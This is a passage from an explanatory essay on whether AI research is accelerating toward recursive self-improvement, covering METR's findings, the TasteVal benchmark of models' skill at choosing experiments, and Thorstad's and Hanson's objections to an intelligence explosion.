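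METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) summarises this as no sign so far of strong diminishing returns. METR's finding is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments is already holding AI research back, but a bottleneck could still appear once AI does much more of the work.

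In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She also reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, set at twice the pace of progress before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met this threshold, but based this on expected rather than observed progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models were already past an early warning threshold.

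### TasteVal: choosing better experiments

If computing power for experiments is scarce, an AI that chooses experiments well is more useful than one that only writes code quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability, which AI researchers call taste. It uses eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models, and the details were kept secret so that models could not learn the answers in advance. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip and could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in coding ability did not matter.

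They also recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results with less than half as much computing, an advantage of 2.3 times (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The computing advantage of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

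Progress in final scores, though, did not accelerate. The scores models reached with the full 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can differ because scores rise slowly near the end of a long attempt. If an expert needs another 20 hours to gain the last few points, a model that is only slightly better can save half the computing. The saving in computing matters more for the feedback loop if companies want the kind of results experts can already achieve. If they need results beyond that level, the slower trend in final scores may be a better guide.

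Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None of these, and none of the human experts' submissions, contained a component that wasn't already in the research literature. About 72 per cent of the human submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent adjusted a standard one and 8 per cent altered an existing component. The test therefore doesn't show that people are more inventive than models, nor does it show whether AI could make the rarer discoveries that open up a new line of research.

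The tasks were easier to score than most AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the computing advantage of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Unlike the best experts, the models seldom repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck. The tasks also didn't require choosing which problems to work on.

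Another part of the study tested how well models could predict an experiment's result before anyone ran it, since an accurate prediction can make the experiment unnecessary. Models had closed about half of the gap between the error of a simple guess and the irreducible error, and on the current trend would close 90 per cent of it by late 2030. Thinking can evidently replace some experiments, though not those whose results no model can yet predict.

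Adding these results to Cunningham and colleagues' model makes self-sustaining acceleration look more likely. If AI directed all research, the acceleration would sustain itself across most of their range of assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. The calculation assumes that taste would improve as fast on a leading company's projects as it did on eight small tasks.

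### Better researchers and more researchers

Estimates of r come from years when companies hired more people of roughly the same ability. Forecasters apply these estimates to AI systems that may differ from any person. A mind that had absorbed the whole research literature might easily find many ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would think of. Past diminishing returns would then be a poor guide, because each new generation of AI might find another set of easy ideas.

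Forecasters can convert researchers' quality into quantity in small steps. Suppose that one standard deviation of ability is worth as much as tripling the number of researchers, and that tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Five standard deviations then count as 243 times as many researchers and make progress 7.6 times as fast. This works even if no number of average researchers could match a genius, as long as each small step in ability brings the same proportional gain as the one before. But nobody has measured whether that remains true above the human range, and the forecast would change substantially if the gains per step grow or shrink there.

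In TasteVal, a limited test, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments. It then did about as well as Opus 5.5, at 42 per cent greater cost. More thinking could therefore make up for a small difference in ability.

Weaker models often did not benefit from extra time. After the first 30 hours, 21 per cent of GPT-5's attempts improved, compared with 43 per cent for the later model Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often stayed close to their first solution and only adjusted its settings. The best expert attempts matched o1's final results with an estimated 7 per cent of the computing o1 used.

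This supports Tadepalli's view that many weak researchers are not equivalent to one strong one, at least when the gap is large. It also suggests that the usual measurements of r understate what better AI researchers could add. His own model shares part of this problem because it counts an AI that becomes better than any person at choosing research directions only as a more efficient worker on that task, so it leaves out an explosion that depends on superhuman taste.

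### Thorstad's and Hanson's doubts

Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not given nearly enough evidence for such an unusual claim. Machine intelligence would have to keep growing faster until it far exceeded human intelligence, whereas most fast growth slows down. He expects this growth to slow too, as new ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks and physical limits hold back progress.

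The Jones model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. This rules out an explosion only if it happens quickly enough to push r below 1, and the estimates don't show that it does. Thorstad's point that exponentially better hardware has brought only linear gains relies on scales such as chess ratings, but the feedback loop depends on how much research a system can do. That amount could be rising exponentially even if test scores rise steadily.

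Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long acceleration would have to last. All the estimates of r come from a short period when hardware was growing and humans did most of the research. An explosion that took AI far beyond people might need r to stay above 1 while software improved 1,000-fold or a million-fold, and there is no evidence about r over such a range.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, has a different objection. He thinks progress comes mostly from many small improvements made by people across the economy, and that no single insight about intelligence makes everything else easy. It would therefore be very hard for one AI project to improve itself faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion with a "betterness explosion", in which people learn how to make things better in general and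 use that knowledge to get even better at it.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more unified than "betterness". Small changes to the brain gave humans an advantage over chimpanzees at almost everything. Language models have since provided some evidence for this, because one general training method has improved translation, programming and mathematics together. But the leading AI companies have stayed fairly close in capability, as Hanson would expect, and they depend on chips, data and money from the wider economy.

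His argument is stronger against a single project leaving everyone else behind than against rapid progress across the industry. A long list of small improvements may especially suit AI systems doing research, since a company can run thousands of copies and have each work on a different improvement. The best TasteVal results came from small improvements of this kind, made by combining and adjusting known methods.
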